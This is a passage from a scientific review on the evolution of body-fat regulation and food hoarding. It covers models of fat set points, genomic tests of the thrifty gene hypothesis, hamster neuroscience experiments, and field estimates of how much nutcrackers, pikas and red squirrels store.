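He also objects that if foraging were no more dangerous than resting, an animal in the Higginson model would keep foraging and fattening indefinitely, which no known animal does. This does not seem to follow, because in the model's equations fat increases the danger from predators during any activity that carries a risk, including resting, and raises energy use. A fat animal would therefore still benefit from becoming thinner.

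To explain the zone of indifference, Speakman offered a new model in which the main benefit of fat is surviving disease instead of starvation. Sick animals often stop eating. Red grouse that his group infected with a parasitic worm ate about a third less than healthy birds and spent 83% less energy on activity. Fat could carry an animal through such a period. If F is the amount of fat, then:

total mortality = a × e^(−bF) + c × e^(gF)

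The first term is the risk from disease, which falls with fat, and the second is the risk from predators, which rises with it. The letters a, b, c and g are positive constants. Mortality is lowest at:

F* = ln(ab / cg) / (b + g)

With a = 1, b = 0.3, c = 0.123 and g = 0.2, the best level is 5 units. Speakman then assumes that natural selection cannot distinguish levels of fat whose mortality is within 5% of the minimum, because conditions keep changing in ways that the animal cannot monitor. Here, the zone of indifference runs from 3.75 to 6.32 units. A much narrower zone would require fat to have enormous effects. In one case with a zone of only about 6% either side of the best level, increasing fat from 1 to 10 units multiplies the risk from predators more than 700,000 times. Speakman concludes that a wide zone is more realistic than a precise set point.

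The 5% tolerance is generous, given that Speakman's argument against thrifty genes relies on an advantage of 0.5%. The equation also gives some support to Higginson and colleagues. Halving c, which makes predators half as dangerous at every level of fat, raises the best level and both edges of the zone by ln 2 / (b + g), or about 1.4 units. The edges move to about 5.1 and 7.7 units. Speakman instead argues that the limits are independent by holding them fixed and showing that a change in predation mainly affects mortality at the upper one.

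The two positions are closer than they seem. If animals also die from causes unrelated to their fat, differences in fat matter less to total mortality as predation falls. The zone then widens, and its upper edge moves further than its lower one. Under the equation, the zone would have no upper edge if predation stopped, because every added unit of fat would reduce mortality. A large fall in predation could therefore produce something like the lopsided pattern that Speakman describes, although the lower limit would probably rise too.

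### Short gluts and constant abundance

In *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*, McNamara, Houston and Higginson explain obesity without relying on frequent famine or drift. They model an animal that normally has to forage but occasionally meets a *glut*, a short period of abundant food, such as when a tree fruits. After a glut, a fat animal can stay at home and live off its reserves. Its fat is useful because it saves the animal dangerous trips, even if food never runs out completely.

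The animal has two targets, one for normal conditions and one for gluts. Let A(x) be its death rate, including deaths from predators, starvation and the health effects of obesity, when it forages just enough to keep its fat at level x. Let R(x) be its death rate at the same fat level while it rests, excluding deaths from predators. The normal target, F_N, is the fat level at which A is lowest.

During a glut, the animal can gain as much fat as it likes, quickly and safely. Each additional unit gives it a little more time at rest before it has to start foraging again. During that extra time its death rate is R at the higher level of fat, instead of the normal A(F_N). Gaining another unit is worthwhile as long as resting at that weight is safer than normal life. The glut target, F_G, is therefore the level at which the two are equal:

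R(F_G) = A(F_N)

This rule suits a world in which gluts are rare, because the animal soon burns off the extra fat. When food is always abundant, an animal with the same rule stays at F_G permanently. It dies at the same rate as its ancestors did, but mostly from obesity instead of predators. The animal still stops gaining weight at a level set by its own rule, but conditions no longer return to normal and bring its weight back down.

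The paper gives specific formulas for the death rates:

A(x) = μ(1 + φx) / (γ − ψ + 1) + κx^β + ρ/x

R(x) = κx^β + ρ/x

Here μ is the danger from predators, κ the harm fat does to health and ρ the frequency of food shortages. The other parameters are how strongly fat increases vulnerability to predators (φ = 2), the abundance of food (γ = 10), the energy used in activity (ψ = 3) and how sharply the harm to health rises with weight (β = 3). The table gives results calculated from these formulas. The standard case uses the paper's values of μ = 0.005, κ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.0001, and each other case changes one of them. Fat is in arbitrary units, and the last column gives deaths from obesity per 1,000 animals per unit of time.

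| Case | Normal target | Glut target | Obesity deaths under constant abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| Predators ten times as dangerous | 0.09 | 0.94 | 8.39 |
| Health cost a tenth as large | 0.26 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Health cost a hundredth as large | 0.28 | 2.35 | 1.29 |
| No health cost | 0.28 | none | 0 |

In the standard case, the glut target is 2.5 times the normal one. More dangerous predators reduce the normal target but raise the glut target, because each day at home is then worth more. If fat does less harm to health, animals become much fatter but no fewer die, since they keep gaining until the danger is about the same as before. McNamara and colleagues use this result to explain why evolution has not made obesity harmless. Ancestral animals were rarely fat for long, so selection to reduce the harm was weak, and any reduction would have led animals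 to fatten more.

The last row corresponds to the case of zero holding cost in the previous section. If fat does not harm health, the animal still has a normal target, because fat makes foraging more dangerous. But in a glut it has no reason to stop, since it can rest safely at any weight. The model therefore leads to open-ended accumulation only if fat does not harm a resting animal.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for people. In the model, obesity is an immediate risk, whereas the diseases it causes develop over years. McNamara and colleagues also acknowledge that hunter-gatherers seldom become obese, so it is hard to see how selection could have shaped a response at weights that people rarely reached. They reply that the model illustrates a general idea and that the harms in it need not be deaths. For example, the benefit of staying at home could be more time to compete for mates.

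### What the genome shows

If famine strongly favoured fat people during the last 12,000 years, the alleles responsible should carry signs of that selection. In 2016, Guanlin Wang and Speakman looked for these signs at 115 points in the genome where a single-letter difference in the DNA had been linked to BMI, using public data on people of African, European, East Asian and American ancestry. Nautilus' *Is Obesity Thrifty or Drifty?* (2016) describes the two main kinds of test. One compares how common an allele is in different populations, because local selection makes it more common in some than in others. The other measures variation in the DNA nearby, because an allele that spreads quickly carries neighbouring DNA with it and leaves unusually little variation there.

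Nine of the 115 variants showed positive selection, no more than in a random sample of 115 from the rest of the genome. Selection had favoured leanness at five of the nine and fatness at the other four. *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* reports that three of the four signals for fatness are more than 30,000 years old. These three are too old to be the result of selection by famines in farming societies.

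The result is strong evidence against the late version of the thrifty gene hypothesis, at least for common variants. It is less informative about the alternatives. Drift predicts no excess of selection, and so does the glut model if every human inherited much the same rule from distant ancestors. The study also examined only differences between people, so it would not have detected a thrifty allele that became fixed long ago. Such an allele could help explain why humans in general fatten easily, though not why some are much fatter than others.

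The 115 variants also explain only about 3% of the variation in BMI, while twin studies attribute 65 to 70% of it to genes. BMI cannot distinguish fat from muscle. Many of the variants may affect other traits, which selection could have favoured or opposed for unrelated reasons.

Part of the unexplained variation may come from alleles found in only a few populations. The best-known candidate is a variant of the gene *CREBRF*, which Minster and colleagues reported in Samoa in 2016. About a quarter of Samoans have it, but it is almost undetectable elsewhere. The long stretches of uniform DNA around it suggest that it spread quickly under selection, and in the laboratory it helps fat cells survive starvation. However, Speakman points out that rapid growth from a small founding population can produce the same pattern by chance. It is also unclear whether the variant's effect on fat cells helps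 people survive starvation.

A broader comparison of populations is equally hard to interpret. *Gene-nutrient interactions and susceptibility to human obesity* cites a study of 9,416 people in 14 European countries, in which differences between populations accounted for 8% of the genetic variance in BMI that the study captured. Either selection or drift could have produced these differences.

### How to tell the three versions apart

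Speakman proposes two observations that would distinguish the models of weight control. If animals have a single set point, losses should tend to follow gains when they are weighed daily. In the settling point and dual intervention point models, changes on successive days should be unrelated. After starvation, animals should overeat if they have a set point or a lower limit, but not if their weight merely settles. Together these observations could reveal a zone of weak control, but they would not show whether famine, predators or gluts had shaped it.

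Comparing animals with different ancestry is a better way to separate the evolutionary explanations. Suppose researchers took descendants of two wild populations, one with a long history of dangerous predators and one with few, and gave both unlimited food in safety. On the drifty account, the first group should stay leaner, because selection kept its ancestors' upper limits low. The glut model predicts the opposite if most of the danger came during foraging, as the second row of the table shows. The thrifty gene hypothesis predicts a difference between populations with different histories of famine, even if their predators were similar.

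The most direct test of the thrifty gene hypothesis in people would be to measure body fat before a famine and then record who survived and how many children they had. Carriers of the *CREBRF* variant would be a natural group to study. The drifty account predicts that people's responses to overfeeding vary widely and depend on mutations in the genes that set the upper limit. Speakman wrote in 2018 that the signal for this limit was still unknown. Without knowing the signal, researchers can measure how much weight people gain, but they cannot tell whether someone who stays lean has a low upper limit or has a higher one that they have not been pushed towards.

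## The view that storing is a drive of its own

The models in the last two sections concern body fat, which an animal can increase only by eating more or using less energy. A hoarding animal can also store food without eating it, by carrying it home. If different mechanisms in the brain control eating and hoarding, a limit on body fat need not limit the hoard.

The strongest evidence for different mechanisms comes from Siberian hamsters, small rodents that carry food in cheek pouches. Timothy Bartness's laboratory at Georgia State University produced most of it.

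### More hoarding, little more eating

Rats and mice usually overeat after a fast. *Diet self-selection and food hoarding after food deprivation by Siberian hamsters* (Day, Mintz and Bartness, 1999) reports that Siberian hamsters hoard more food instead.

*Neuropeptide Y-Mediated Control of Appetitive and Consummatory Ingestive Behaviors in Siberian Hamsters* (Dailey, 2007) describes the apparatus the laboratory used to study this behaviour. About 1.5 m of winding plastic tube connects two cages. The upper cage contains water, food and a running wheel. The lower one, which serves as a burrow, is dark and contains nesting material. Some hamsters must turn the wheel 10 times to earn each 75 mg pellet. Others get free food and a working wheel, or free food and a locked wheel, which lets the researchers separate the effect of working for food from that of exercise. Pellets in the burrow or the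 cheek pouches count as hoarded, and pellets missing from the apparatus count as eaten.

Dailey fasted Siberian hamsters for 56 hours because 12 to 24 hours without food hardly increases hoarding in captive animals, which are almost 50% fat, compared with about 25% in the wild. Hamsters with plenty of food still hoard a little. In one of Dailey's experiments, they hoarded an average of fewer than 10 pellets (0.75 g) a day. Because this baseline is so low, a very large percentage increase in hoarding can amount to a modest quantity of food.

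### Ghrelin, NPY and AgRP

Levels of the stomach hormone ghrelin rise during a fast. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues describe an experiment in which hamsters received enough ghrelin to match the level after 48 hours without food. The hamsters ate slightly more at first and then hoarded much more for a long time. Thomas, Ryu and Bartness injected ghrelin directly into a fluid-filled space in the brain next to the hypothalamus. This also increased foraging and hoarding, unless the hamsters had received a drug that blocks the ghrelin receptor.

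It is less clear how much a fasting hamster's own ghrelin contributes. The receptor blocker held back the effects of a fast for up to four hours, according to Nutrition Insight's *brain receptors for hunger hormone control food intake*. But Teubner and Bartness's *Anti-ghrelin Spiegelmer inhibits exogenous ghrelin-induced increases in food intake, hoarding, and neural* reports that a molecule that neutralises ghrelin itself stopped hamsters from hoarding more after a ghrelin injection, but not after a fast. Ghrelin is therefore enough to increase hoarding, but a fast must produce other signals that can do the same.

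Fasting and ghrelin both stimulate the brain cells that release NPY and AgRP. Dailey injected NPY into two parts of the hamster hypothalamus that receive fibres from these cells, the *paraventricular nucleus* and the *perifornical area*. Hoarding increased by roughly 200 to 800%, and the hamsters hoarded as much in one hour as they normally would in a day. After injections into the paraventricular nucleus, eating rose by 200 to 300% at the first measurement, but the total eaten over 24 hours did not change. Hamsters that had to run for their food earned fewer pellets than usual but hoarded more of them. After injections into the perifornical area, eating rose by 25 to 600%, depending on when it was measured, and foraging eventually increased too.

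NPY acts on several types of receptor. In Siberian hamsters, a drug that activates the Y1 receptor mainly increases hoarding, while one that activates the Y5 receptor mainly increases eating. This suggests that the brain uses Y1 for storing and Y5 for eating, though other results make the division less clear. Keen-Rhinehart and Bartness (2007), in *NPY Y1 receptor is involved in ghrelin- and fasting-induced increases in foraging*, link Y1 to increased eating as well as to foraging and hoarding. *Y1 and Y5 Receptors Are Both Required for the Regulation of Food* reports that mice need both receptors for normal control of eating.

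Dailey also gave fasted hamsters a Y1 blocker just before returning their food. In the perifornical area, the drug reduced hoarding at some point in all three groups, although hoarding rebounded between two and four hours in the hamsters that ran for their food. In the paraventricular nucleus, it reduced hoarding only in the hamsters that ran for their food. It also made those hamsters eat more, while it made hamsters with free food and a working wheel eat less. The Y1 receptor therefore contributes to hoarding after a fast, but it also affects eating, and its effects depend partly on whether the hamsters have to run for their food.

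Research on the receptors that AgRP blocks also partly separates hoarding from eating. These receptors normally reduce appetite, and the drug MTII activates them. In *MTII attenuates ghrelin- and food deprivation-induced increases in food hoarding and food*, Keen-Rhinehart and Bartness (2007) found that MTII eliminated the extra eating after a fast but only reduced the extra hoarding.

Eating and hoarding also differ in their timing. When researchers in Bartness's laboratory injected NPY and AgRP together, eating increased within an hour, but extra hoarding appeared only after 4 to 14 hours, as Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues recount. The paraventricular nucleus and the perifornical area were active at both times. Two more regions, part of the amygdala and a small area called the *subzona incerta*, became active only when hoarding increased. When the researchers combined doses of NPY and AgRP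 that were each too small to have an effect alone, hoarding increased.

### What happens when part of the circuit is missing

Injections show what can increase hoarding. To test which cells hamsters need for it, Dailey used a toxin attached to NPY, which enters and kills cells that have NPY receptors. Dailey targeted the paraventricular nucleus in some hamsters and, in others, the *arcuate nucleus*, a part of the hypothalamus that makes most of the brain's NPY. The table compares each group with hamsters that received an inactive version of the toxin.

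| Cells destroyed | Group | Usual eating | Usual hoarding | Hoarding after a fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraventricular nucleus | Runs for food | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Paraventricular nucleus | Free food, working wheel | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Paraventricular nucleus | Free food, locked wheel | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Arcuate nucleus | Runs for food | Lower | No change | Higher |
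| Arcuate nucleus | Free food, working wheel | No change | No change | No change |
| Arcuate nucleus | Free food, locked wheel | Lower | No change | No change |

The clearest result comes from the hamsters that ran for their food. Damage to the paraventricular nucleus reduced their usual hoarding but not their usual eating, while damage to the arcuate nucleus did the reverse. Neither behaviour can therefore depend entirely on the cells that the other needs. This is stronger evidence than finding that a treatment affects one behaviour more than the other, because such a treatment might be too weak to affect both. The pattern did not hold in hamsters with a locked wheel, in which damage to the paraventricular nucleus increased both behaviours under normal conditions.

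After a fast, the hamsters with arcuate damage that ran for their food hoarded more than the undamaged ones. Dailey had expected the damage to prevent the rise in hoarding, because fasting increases NPY production in the arcuate nucleus. In a separate experiment, Dailey damaged the nucleus by injecting newborn hamsters with monosodium glutamate, which kills many of its cells. As adults, these animals also hoarded more than usual after a fast, although they ate no more. Dailey puts the damaged animals' hoarding in both experiments at 100% above that of the undamaged animals.

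These results do not rule out a role for the arcuate nucleus in a normal hamster. Neither method destroyed all of its cells, and both also killed cells that reduce appetite. NPY fibres remained in the paraventricular nucleus and the perifornical area, some of them perhaps from the brainstem. These regions also seemed to have developed more Y1 receptors, which would make them more sensitive to the remaining NPY. The damaged brain may therefore have compensated for the loss, or even overcompensated.

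### Evidence for a shared signal

The main difficulty for the view that hoarding is fully independent of eating is that both respond to leptin, a hormone that signals the size of the fat reserves. Keen-Rhinehart and Bartness (2008), in *Leptin inhibits food-deprivation-induced increases in food intake and food hoarding*, found that giving hamsters leptin reduced both eating and hoarding after a fast. If hoarding served a purpose entirely its own, there would be no obvious reason for it to depend on the size of the fat reserves.

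*Caloric density affects food hoarding and intake by Siberian hamsters* (Wood, 1996) reports that the increase in hoarding after a fast or food restriction is proportional to the loss of body mass, which is mainly fat. This suggests that hamsters treat body fat and hoarded food as parts of one energy store and add to the hoard when fat falls. Siberian hamsters do not hoard more when their body fat is at its winter low, so hoarding appears to increase in response to a deficit relative to the set point rather than to thinness itself.

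The effect also fades after food returns. *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior* reports a study of food restriction in female Syrian hamsters, a related species. The amount they hoarded in 90-minute tests rose gradually to a peak after 12 days of restriction, then fell over the next eight days of unlimited food. The amount they ate in the tests did not change significantly. Activity in a group of cells in the hypothalamus rose and fell with hoarding.

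A shared signal could explain why hamsters hoard much more but eat only a little more. A full hamster stops eating but can keep carrying pellets for hours. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues argue that hoarding measures motivation better than eating, because an animal's capacity to eat and digest food limits its intake. If one deficit signal increased both behaviours, eating would soon reach its limit and most of the increase would be in hoarding. The early rise in eating followed by a long rise in hoarding fits this explanation as well as it fits two separate drives.

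Brandt's voles live on the grasslands of Inner Mongolia and hoard food for winter. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2011, *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation Are Associated with Activation*) fasted voles for 48 hours and then returned their food. Voles that could not hoard ate 33% more than unfasted voles in the next two hours. Voles with a tube leading from the food to a home cage hoarded 140% more and ate no more than usual. For these voles, eating and hoarding seem to be alternative responses to the same deficit. If the two drives were independent, access to a hoarding site should not have removed the extra eating, unless carrying food left less time to eat. The experiment was small, with seven voles in each group, and the researchers had excluded 6 of 20 voles from the hoarding test because they hoarded little or nothing.

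### Rats, birds and other rodents

Rats provide the simplest evidence that hoarding can correct a deficit. In 1980, Michel Fantino and Michel Cabanac reported that rats below a certain body weight hoarded in proportion to how far below it they were. If W is the rat's weight and W₀ is the threshold, then for any weight below the threshold:

amount hoarded = k × (W₀ − W)

The feedback formula from the first section applies here, with hoarding as the correction. Fantino and Cabanac used it to estimate the set point for body weight. They measured how much rats hoarded at several reduced weights, drew a line through the results and extended it to the weight at which hoarding would reach zero. The method treats hoarding as a measure of the same deficit that makes a rat hungry.

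Later experiments by Cabanac's group used the threshold to measure how treatments affect hunger. According to Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues, hunger on this measure increased with exposure to cold and with low doses of glucocorticoids, which are stress hormones from the adrenal glands. It decreased when the adrenal glands were removed or when rats were given CRH, the brain hormone that starts the stress response. On this account, a rat of normal weight has little reason to hoard, and its hoard would grow without limit only if its weight stayed below the threshold indefinitely.

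Birds evolved hoarding separately from rodents, and coal tits, small woodland birds that hide seeds, respond to the hormone ghrelin in the opposite way to hamsters. In 2018, Lindsay Henderson and colleagues reported that ghrelin injections reduced both hoarding and weight gain in these birds, as did leptin. Hoarding and weight gain still moved in the same direction, as they would if one signal affected both.

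Not all rodents that hoard share hamsters' preference for hoarding over eating after a fast. One species of jird, a desert rodent, hoards large amounts in the field, but when short of food in the laboratory, it stops hoarding and eats more, according to Zhang and colleagues.

If storing is a drive of its own, storing food might be rewarding in itself. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues cite a study of Mongolian gerbils in which hoarding activated cells that make dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation and reward. They suggest that animals that tend to hoard, or have hoarded before, may find it especially rewarding. That would give a well-fed gerbil a reason to keep storing food.

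Zhang and colleagues looked for the same activity in voles. They counted cells containing Fos, a protein that appears in nerve cells after they have been active. In the *ventral tegmental area*, a midbrain region important for reward, a larger share of dopamine cells was active after fasted voles ate or hoarded, but not after fasting alone. Fasting alone did activate cells that make orexin, a peptide involved in wakefulness and appetite. The orexin cells may therefore respond to the deficit itself, while the dopamine cells respond to finding food or doing something with it.

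Hoarding and eating both activated dopamine cells in the same region, so these results don't show that hoarding has a reward separate from that of eating. The voles in the hoarding test also ate, so eating might have caused some of the activity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that showing that dopamine or orexin causes either behaviour would require experiments with drugs that alter these systems.

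### Separate outputs or a separate goal

The hamster experiments show that eating and hoarding use partly different circuits, but the two could still serve the same goal. A cold person may shiver and put on a coat. These responses use different nerves and muscles, and a drug could stop one without the other, but both keep the body warm. Eating and hoarding could similarly be two outputs of a system that responds to lost fat. The effects of leptin, the proportional response in hamsters and rats, and the substitution in voles all favour this interpretation. Still, well-fed hamsters also hoard a little, which a fat deficit does not easily explain.

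A simple equation separates the possibilities. Let H be the amount of food an animal hoards in a day, F its body fat, F* the set point for fat, and S the size of its hoard. All are in units of energy, and H cannot fall below zero:

H = b + k(F* − F) − mS

Here b is the amount the animal would hoard each day with normal fat and an empty burrow. The constant k expresses how strongly a loss of fat increases hoarding, and m how strongly the existing hoard reduces it. If m is above zero, the hoard stops growing at:

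S* = [b + k(F* − F)] / m

Suppose b is 8 pellets a day and m is 0.1. With normal fat, the hoard stops growing at 80 pellets. A fat deficit that adds 20 pellets a day raises that level to 280 pellets, and the level falls back to 80 as the fat returns.

If b and m are both zero, the animal hoards only in response to lost fat and stops when the fat returns, however small the hoard. If b is above zero and m is zero, it hoards every day however full its burrow is, and only a lack of food or space would stop it. Wood's idea of a single energy store corresponds to k and m being equal, so that a unit of energy has the same effect in the hoard as in fat.

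Most of the experiments in this section changed F, or the signals that represent it, so they give evidence about k but little about m. In Dailey's tests, every hamster began with an empty burrow, and the measurements after a fast lasted only 24 hours. These measurements could show that a fasted hamster hoards faster, but not whether its hoard would eventually become large enough to make it stop, so the stopping test remains undecided.

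Dailey cites an earlier experiment in which hamsters hoarded more than usual when they had to run a little for each pellet, but not when they had to run further. Hoarding therefore depends on the effort of acquiring food, but the cost test concerns the burden of keeping a store.

The deciding experiment would change the size of the hoard while keeping body fat constant. Researchers could let hamsters reach a stable weight with unlimited food, then add or remove pellets from their burrows every day for several weeks, scanning the animals regularly to check that their fat had not changed. They would repeat this with hamsters whose fat they kept low by controlling their meals. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

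| What controls hoarding | Normal fat, empty burrow | Normal fat, full burrow | Low fat, full burrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of fat only | No hoarding | No hoarding | Hoarding |
| Fat and hoard as one store | Hoarding | No hoarding | Hoarding if the hoard does not make up for the lost fat |
| A target for the hoard only | Hoarding | No hoarding | No hoarding |
| A drive with no target | Hoarding | Hoarding | Hoarding |

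A hamster that stopped hoarding might have run out of room. To check this, the researchers could fill some burrows with inedible pellets of the same size. They could also follow Wood, who varied the energy content of hamsters' food to test whether they regulate the energy in the hoard. If hamsters with normal fat stopped at the same number of pellets regardless of the food's energy content, they would be responding to the hoard's bulk rather than its energy.

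## Whether food cachers stop when they have enough

In the hamster experiments, the burrow started empty and the animals rarely had time to fill it. Wild animals may store food for weeks or months, and field biologists' estimates of how much some of them accumulate are often well above what the animal seems to need for the winter. Some of the food will rot or disappear, and the animal may be storing extra to allow for that, so a surplus does not show that it would never stop.

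### Scatter hoards and larders

A *larder hoarder* keeps many items in one place. The North American red squirrel piles spruce cones in a *midden*, a heap of old cone scales whose cool, damp interior keeps the cones from opening. Stanford University's *Hoarding Food* shows a larder kept by a family group of acorn woodpeckers. A *scatter hoarder* hides one or a few items in each of many places. Donald (2010), in *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrels (Tamiasciurus hudsonicus) in Kluane, Yukon*, explains that a larder saves its owner from searching for food in winter but is conspicuous, so the owner must be able to defend it. Scatter hoarding probably evolved in animals that cannot defend a larder.

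In 1978, Malte Andersson and John Krebs asked how hoarding could evolve at all if other animals can take the food. They concluded that the hoarder must be more likely than the others to recover it. Suppose a stored item will be worth V when food is scarce, and storing it costs k. The hoarder recovers it with probability h, and any other given member of the group finds it with probability o. The hoarder then does better than a neighbour that stores nothing only if:

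(h − o) × V > k

If h and o are equal, the neighbour benefits as much as the hoarder without storing anything. The condition applies to each item separately, so it limits the size of the hoard only if further items become less valuable or harder to store.

An animal can store much more energy in a hoard than it could carry as fat. Vander Wall (1988), in *Foraging of Clark's Nutcrackers on Rapidly Changing Pine Seed Resources*, studied Clark's nutcracker, a scatter-hoarding relative of the crows, in the mountains of Utah. He estimated that each bird stored 6.12 kg of pine seeds in the autumn of 1980, containing about 141 MJ of energy. Fat tissue with the same energy would weigh about 4.7 kg, while a nutcracker weighs about 130 g.

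Small birds may gain from hoarding even within a single day. In a 1990 model by McNamara, Houston and Krebs, a bird can store food early and retrieve it shortly before dark, so it carries its overnight fat for less of the day. Birds that store a lot of food do not necessarily get fat. Willow tits are among the most active hoarders, but Brodin notes that small northern birds regulate their winter fat closely.

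### Amounts stored and amounts needed

Some of the best data are on Clark's nutcracker. Vander Wall's estimate of the hoard for 1978, when the birds harvested two species of pine, was smaller than the 1980 figure. Tomback (1982), in *Dispersal of whitebark pine seeds by Clark's nutcracker*, put the annual hoard at about 32,000 whitebark pine seeds per bird. Elsewhere, Tomback cites Vander Wall and Russell Balda's estimate of 22,000 to 33,000 piñon pine seeds for northern Arizona.

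Pikas, small relatives of rabbits that live among mountain rocks, collect plants and dry them in haypiles. In *The Function of Haypiles of Pikas*, Dearing dug up the haypiles of American pikas in Colorado just after the animals had finished building them. The piles held enough food for 350 days. After allowing for decay and for what was left in spring, Dearing estimated that the pikas ate at least 175 days' worth over the winter.

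| Animal | Amount stored | Multiple of the amount needed or eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's nutcracker, Utah, 1978 | 16,300 limber pine and 7,400 piñon seeds | 1.8 |
| Clark's nutcracker, Utah, 1980 | 17,900 piñon seeds | 2.6 |
| Clark's nutcracker, Arizona | 22,000–33,000 piñon seeds | 2.2–3.3 |
| Clark's nutcracker, whitebark pine | about 32,000 seeds | 3–5 |
| American pika, Colorado | 350 days of food | 2 at most |
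| Collared pika, Yukon | 177 days of food (median) | – |
| Red squirrel, Yukon | 12,000–16,000 cones | – |
| Willow tit | 50,000 or more items a year | – |

The last three rows have no multiple because they lack a matching estimate of need. Other evidence suggests that many of these animals don't store a surplus. The figure for collared pikas comes from a simulation based on filmed trips and measured haypiles. In that simulation, up to a quarter of the haypiles held less than 90 days of food. In one of the two years studied, pikas that began haying before the end of July survived best, so those that started later may not have stored enough. Estimates of how much of the willow tit's winter diet comes from stored food range from 25 to 85%, so the birds also depend on food they find during the winter.

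The squirrel figure is from *Red Squirrels and Arctic Ground Squirrels*. Among 35 squirrels, Donald found that those with more cones in autumn were more likely to be alive in spring, so the hoard was too small for at least some of them. Hoard size had no clear effect on survival at a site where researchers had provided extra food.

### A nutcracker's budget

Vander Wall calculated the 1980 hoard from timed observations. The pouch under a nutcracker's tongue holds about 30 piñon seeds. At the end of September, when the cones were open, a bird needed 10.6 minutes to fill the pouch, 10.3 minutes to fly to the storage area and back, and 3.8 minutes to bury the seeds. A trip therefore took just under 25 minutes. Vander Wall assumed that the birds spent half of each day, or 330 minutes, on this work, which allowed 13 trips.

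In early September the cones were still closed, and the birds could make only about five trips a day. By mid-November the cones were nearly empty, and the estimate fell to one trip a day. The estimated total for the season is 598 trips, or about 17,900 seeds. Vander Wall considers this conservative because the birds seemed to work for much more than half the day at the peak of the harvest.

Each seed contains about 7.9 kJ, of which a nutcracker digests roughly 90%. The bird needs about 49,500 kJ to live from mid-October to mid-April, which comes to about 7,000 seeds, or 232 trips. If the number of daily trips rose steadily through September, the average bird had stored that much by about 28 September. It continued for about seven more weeks, and its rate fell only as the cones emptied, so having enough food for one winter does not make a nutcracker stop.

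The surplus may simply cover losses. A bird with the 1980 hoard could have lost 61% of its seeds and still had enough for winter. But losses continue while the bird is eating, so their timing matters as well. Suppose that a share λ of the remaining seeds disappears each day, and that the hoard would last D days without any loss. If the bird eats a constant amount each day, the hoard lasts:

T = ln(1 + λD) / λ

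D is about 323 days for the 1978 hoard and 468 days for the 1980 hoard, while the winter in Vander Wall's estimate lasts about 182 days.

| Seeds lost per day | 1978 hoard lasts | 1980 hoard lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 323 days | 468 days |
| 0.5% | 192 days | 241 days |
| 1% | 144 days | 174 days |
| 2% | 100 days | 117 days |
| 5% | 57 days | 64 days |

At a loss of 1% a day, neither hoard would last the winter. Vander Wall did not measure the actual rate. Donald cites a review that puts theft from long-term hoarders at 2 to 30% a day. A nutcracker could not live mainly on its hoard at those rates, so its losses are probably lower. The birds also find some other food in winter.

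A hoard of 1.8 times the winter need may not be a surplus, because nutcrackers still need seeds after April. They use their hoards to breed early and to feed their young through the summer, and Vander Wall saw birds recovering seeds in August, when the next crop was ripening. At the winter rate of consumption, the 1978 hoard would not have lasted a full year even without losses.

Tomback concluded that in some years the nutcracker population probably stores more whitebark pine seeds than it can use. Some of the forgotten or unneeded seeds germinate, and 25% of the seedlings from nutcracker caches were still alive by their fourth year.

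### When theft limits the hoard

Theft can stop a hoard from growing even if the owner never stops storing. If an animal adds A items a day and loses a share λ of its hoard each day, gains equal losses when the hoard reaches A/λ items. In experiments with marsh tits, 28 to 62% of seeds hidden by researchers disappeared within a day. At those rates, the hoard of a bird that stored 100 seeds a day would level off at about 160 to 360 seeds because of theft, which fits the view that the upper limit comes from outside the animal.

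Seeds hidden by people may disappear faster or more slowly than those hidden by birds. But marsh tits make most of their recovery attempts within two days, so they seem to use their hoards before thieves can take most of the seeds.

Larders can be much safer from theft. In Kluane in the Yukon, Donald marked cones in red squirrels' middens and searched for them in other middens. Thieves had taken only 0.3% of the cones, and only 14% of the squirrels had stolen any. This makes the Kluane squirrels especially useful for testing whether cachers stop when they have enough, because theft would hardly limit a hoard that kept growing. A study in Vermont, however, found that red squirrels there lost about a quarter of their stores to theft.

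### Insurance against failed crops

The Kluane squirrels also have a good reason to store more than one winter's food. White spruce produces huge cone crops, called *masts*, at irregular intervals. *A future food boom rescues the negative effects of early-life adversity* reports six masts in 32 years, separated by 3 to 7 years with little or no food from the trees. According to Northern Woodlands' *Seed Money*, a midden may contain as many as 20,000 cones, which stay edible for several years. Under the simple formula for the best store, a very large hoard can be justified when shortages are long and little is lost by keeping food.

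Nutcrackers' hoards provide less insurance against crop failure. Their 1980 hoard would have lasted about 15 months at most, not long enough to cover a long run of failed crops. When pine crops fail, nutcrackers sometimes leave the mountains and winter in deserts and plains.

Extra food may also have uses other than preventing starvation. In *Effects of food store quality on hibernation performance in common hamsters*, only about half of the animals hibernated, apparently because their large stores allowed them to stay warm instead. Male red squirrels usually have larger hoards than females, and hoard size is more closely related to reproduction in males. It is difficult to say how much food is "enough" for an animal when food beyond the minimum can still be valuable.

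The squirrels often die with many cones uneaten, and the next occupant of the territory inherits them. Some mothers leave part or all of their territory to their young, so a large hoard may sometimes benefit the owner's offspring. If a stranger takes over the territory instead, the squirrel that stored the remaining cones gains nothing from them.

During a mast, squirrels stop storing cones while more are still available. Researchers estimated how many cones were on individual territories in the Yukon and how many the owners stored. In the mast year, most squirrels stored less than 10% of the cones available. On the best territories, hoarding also levelled off in ordinary years.

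The squirrels may have run out of time, so this result is weaker evidence that they stop when they have enough than it appears. They begin cutting cones in late August or early September and finish by the end of September. A squirrel that can store only a certain number of cones a day would end the month with much the same hoard however many were left on the trees, even if it had no target.

An internal seasonal timer could also end hoarding. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* notes that tits and chickadees hoard most in autumn, and that black-capped chickadees hoard more as the days shorten. It adds that researchers know relatively little about how these birds decide whether to store a particular item. Vinken (2025), in *Energy management and foraging behaviour in food hoarding paridae*, likewise says that researchers do not fully understand what controls hoarding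 in this family, either across the seasons or from one decision to the next.

### Adding to hoards and taking from them

Few researchers have changed the size of an animal's hoard to see how the animal responds, but a team in the Yukon did so with red squirrels. During the caching season, they added cones to 12 middens, removed cones from 12 others, and recorded the squirrels' activity with tags.

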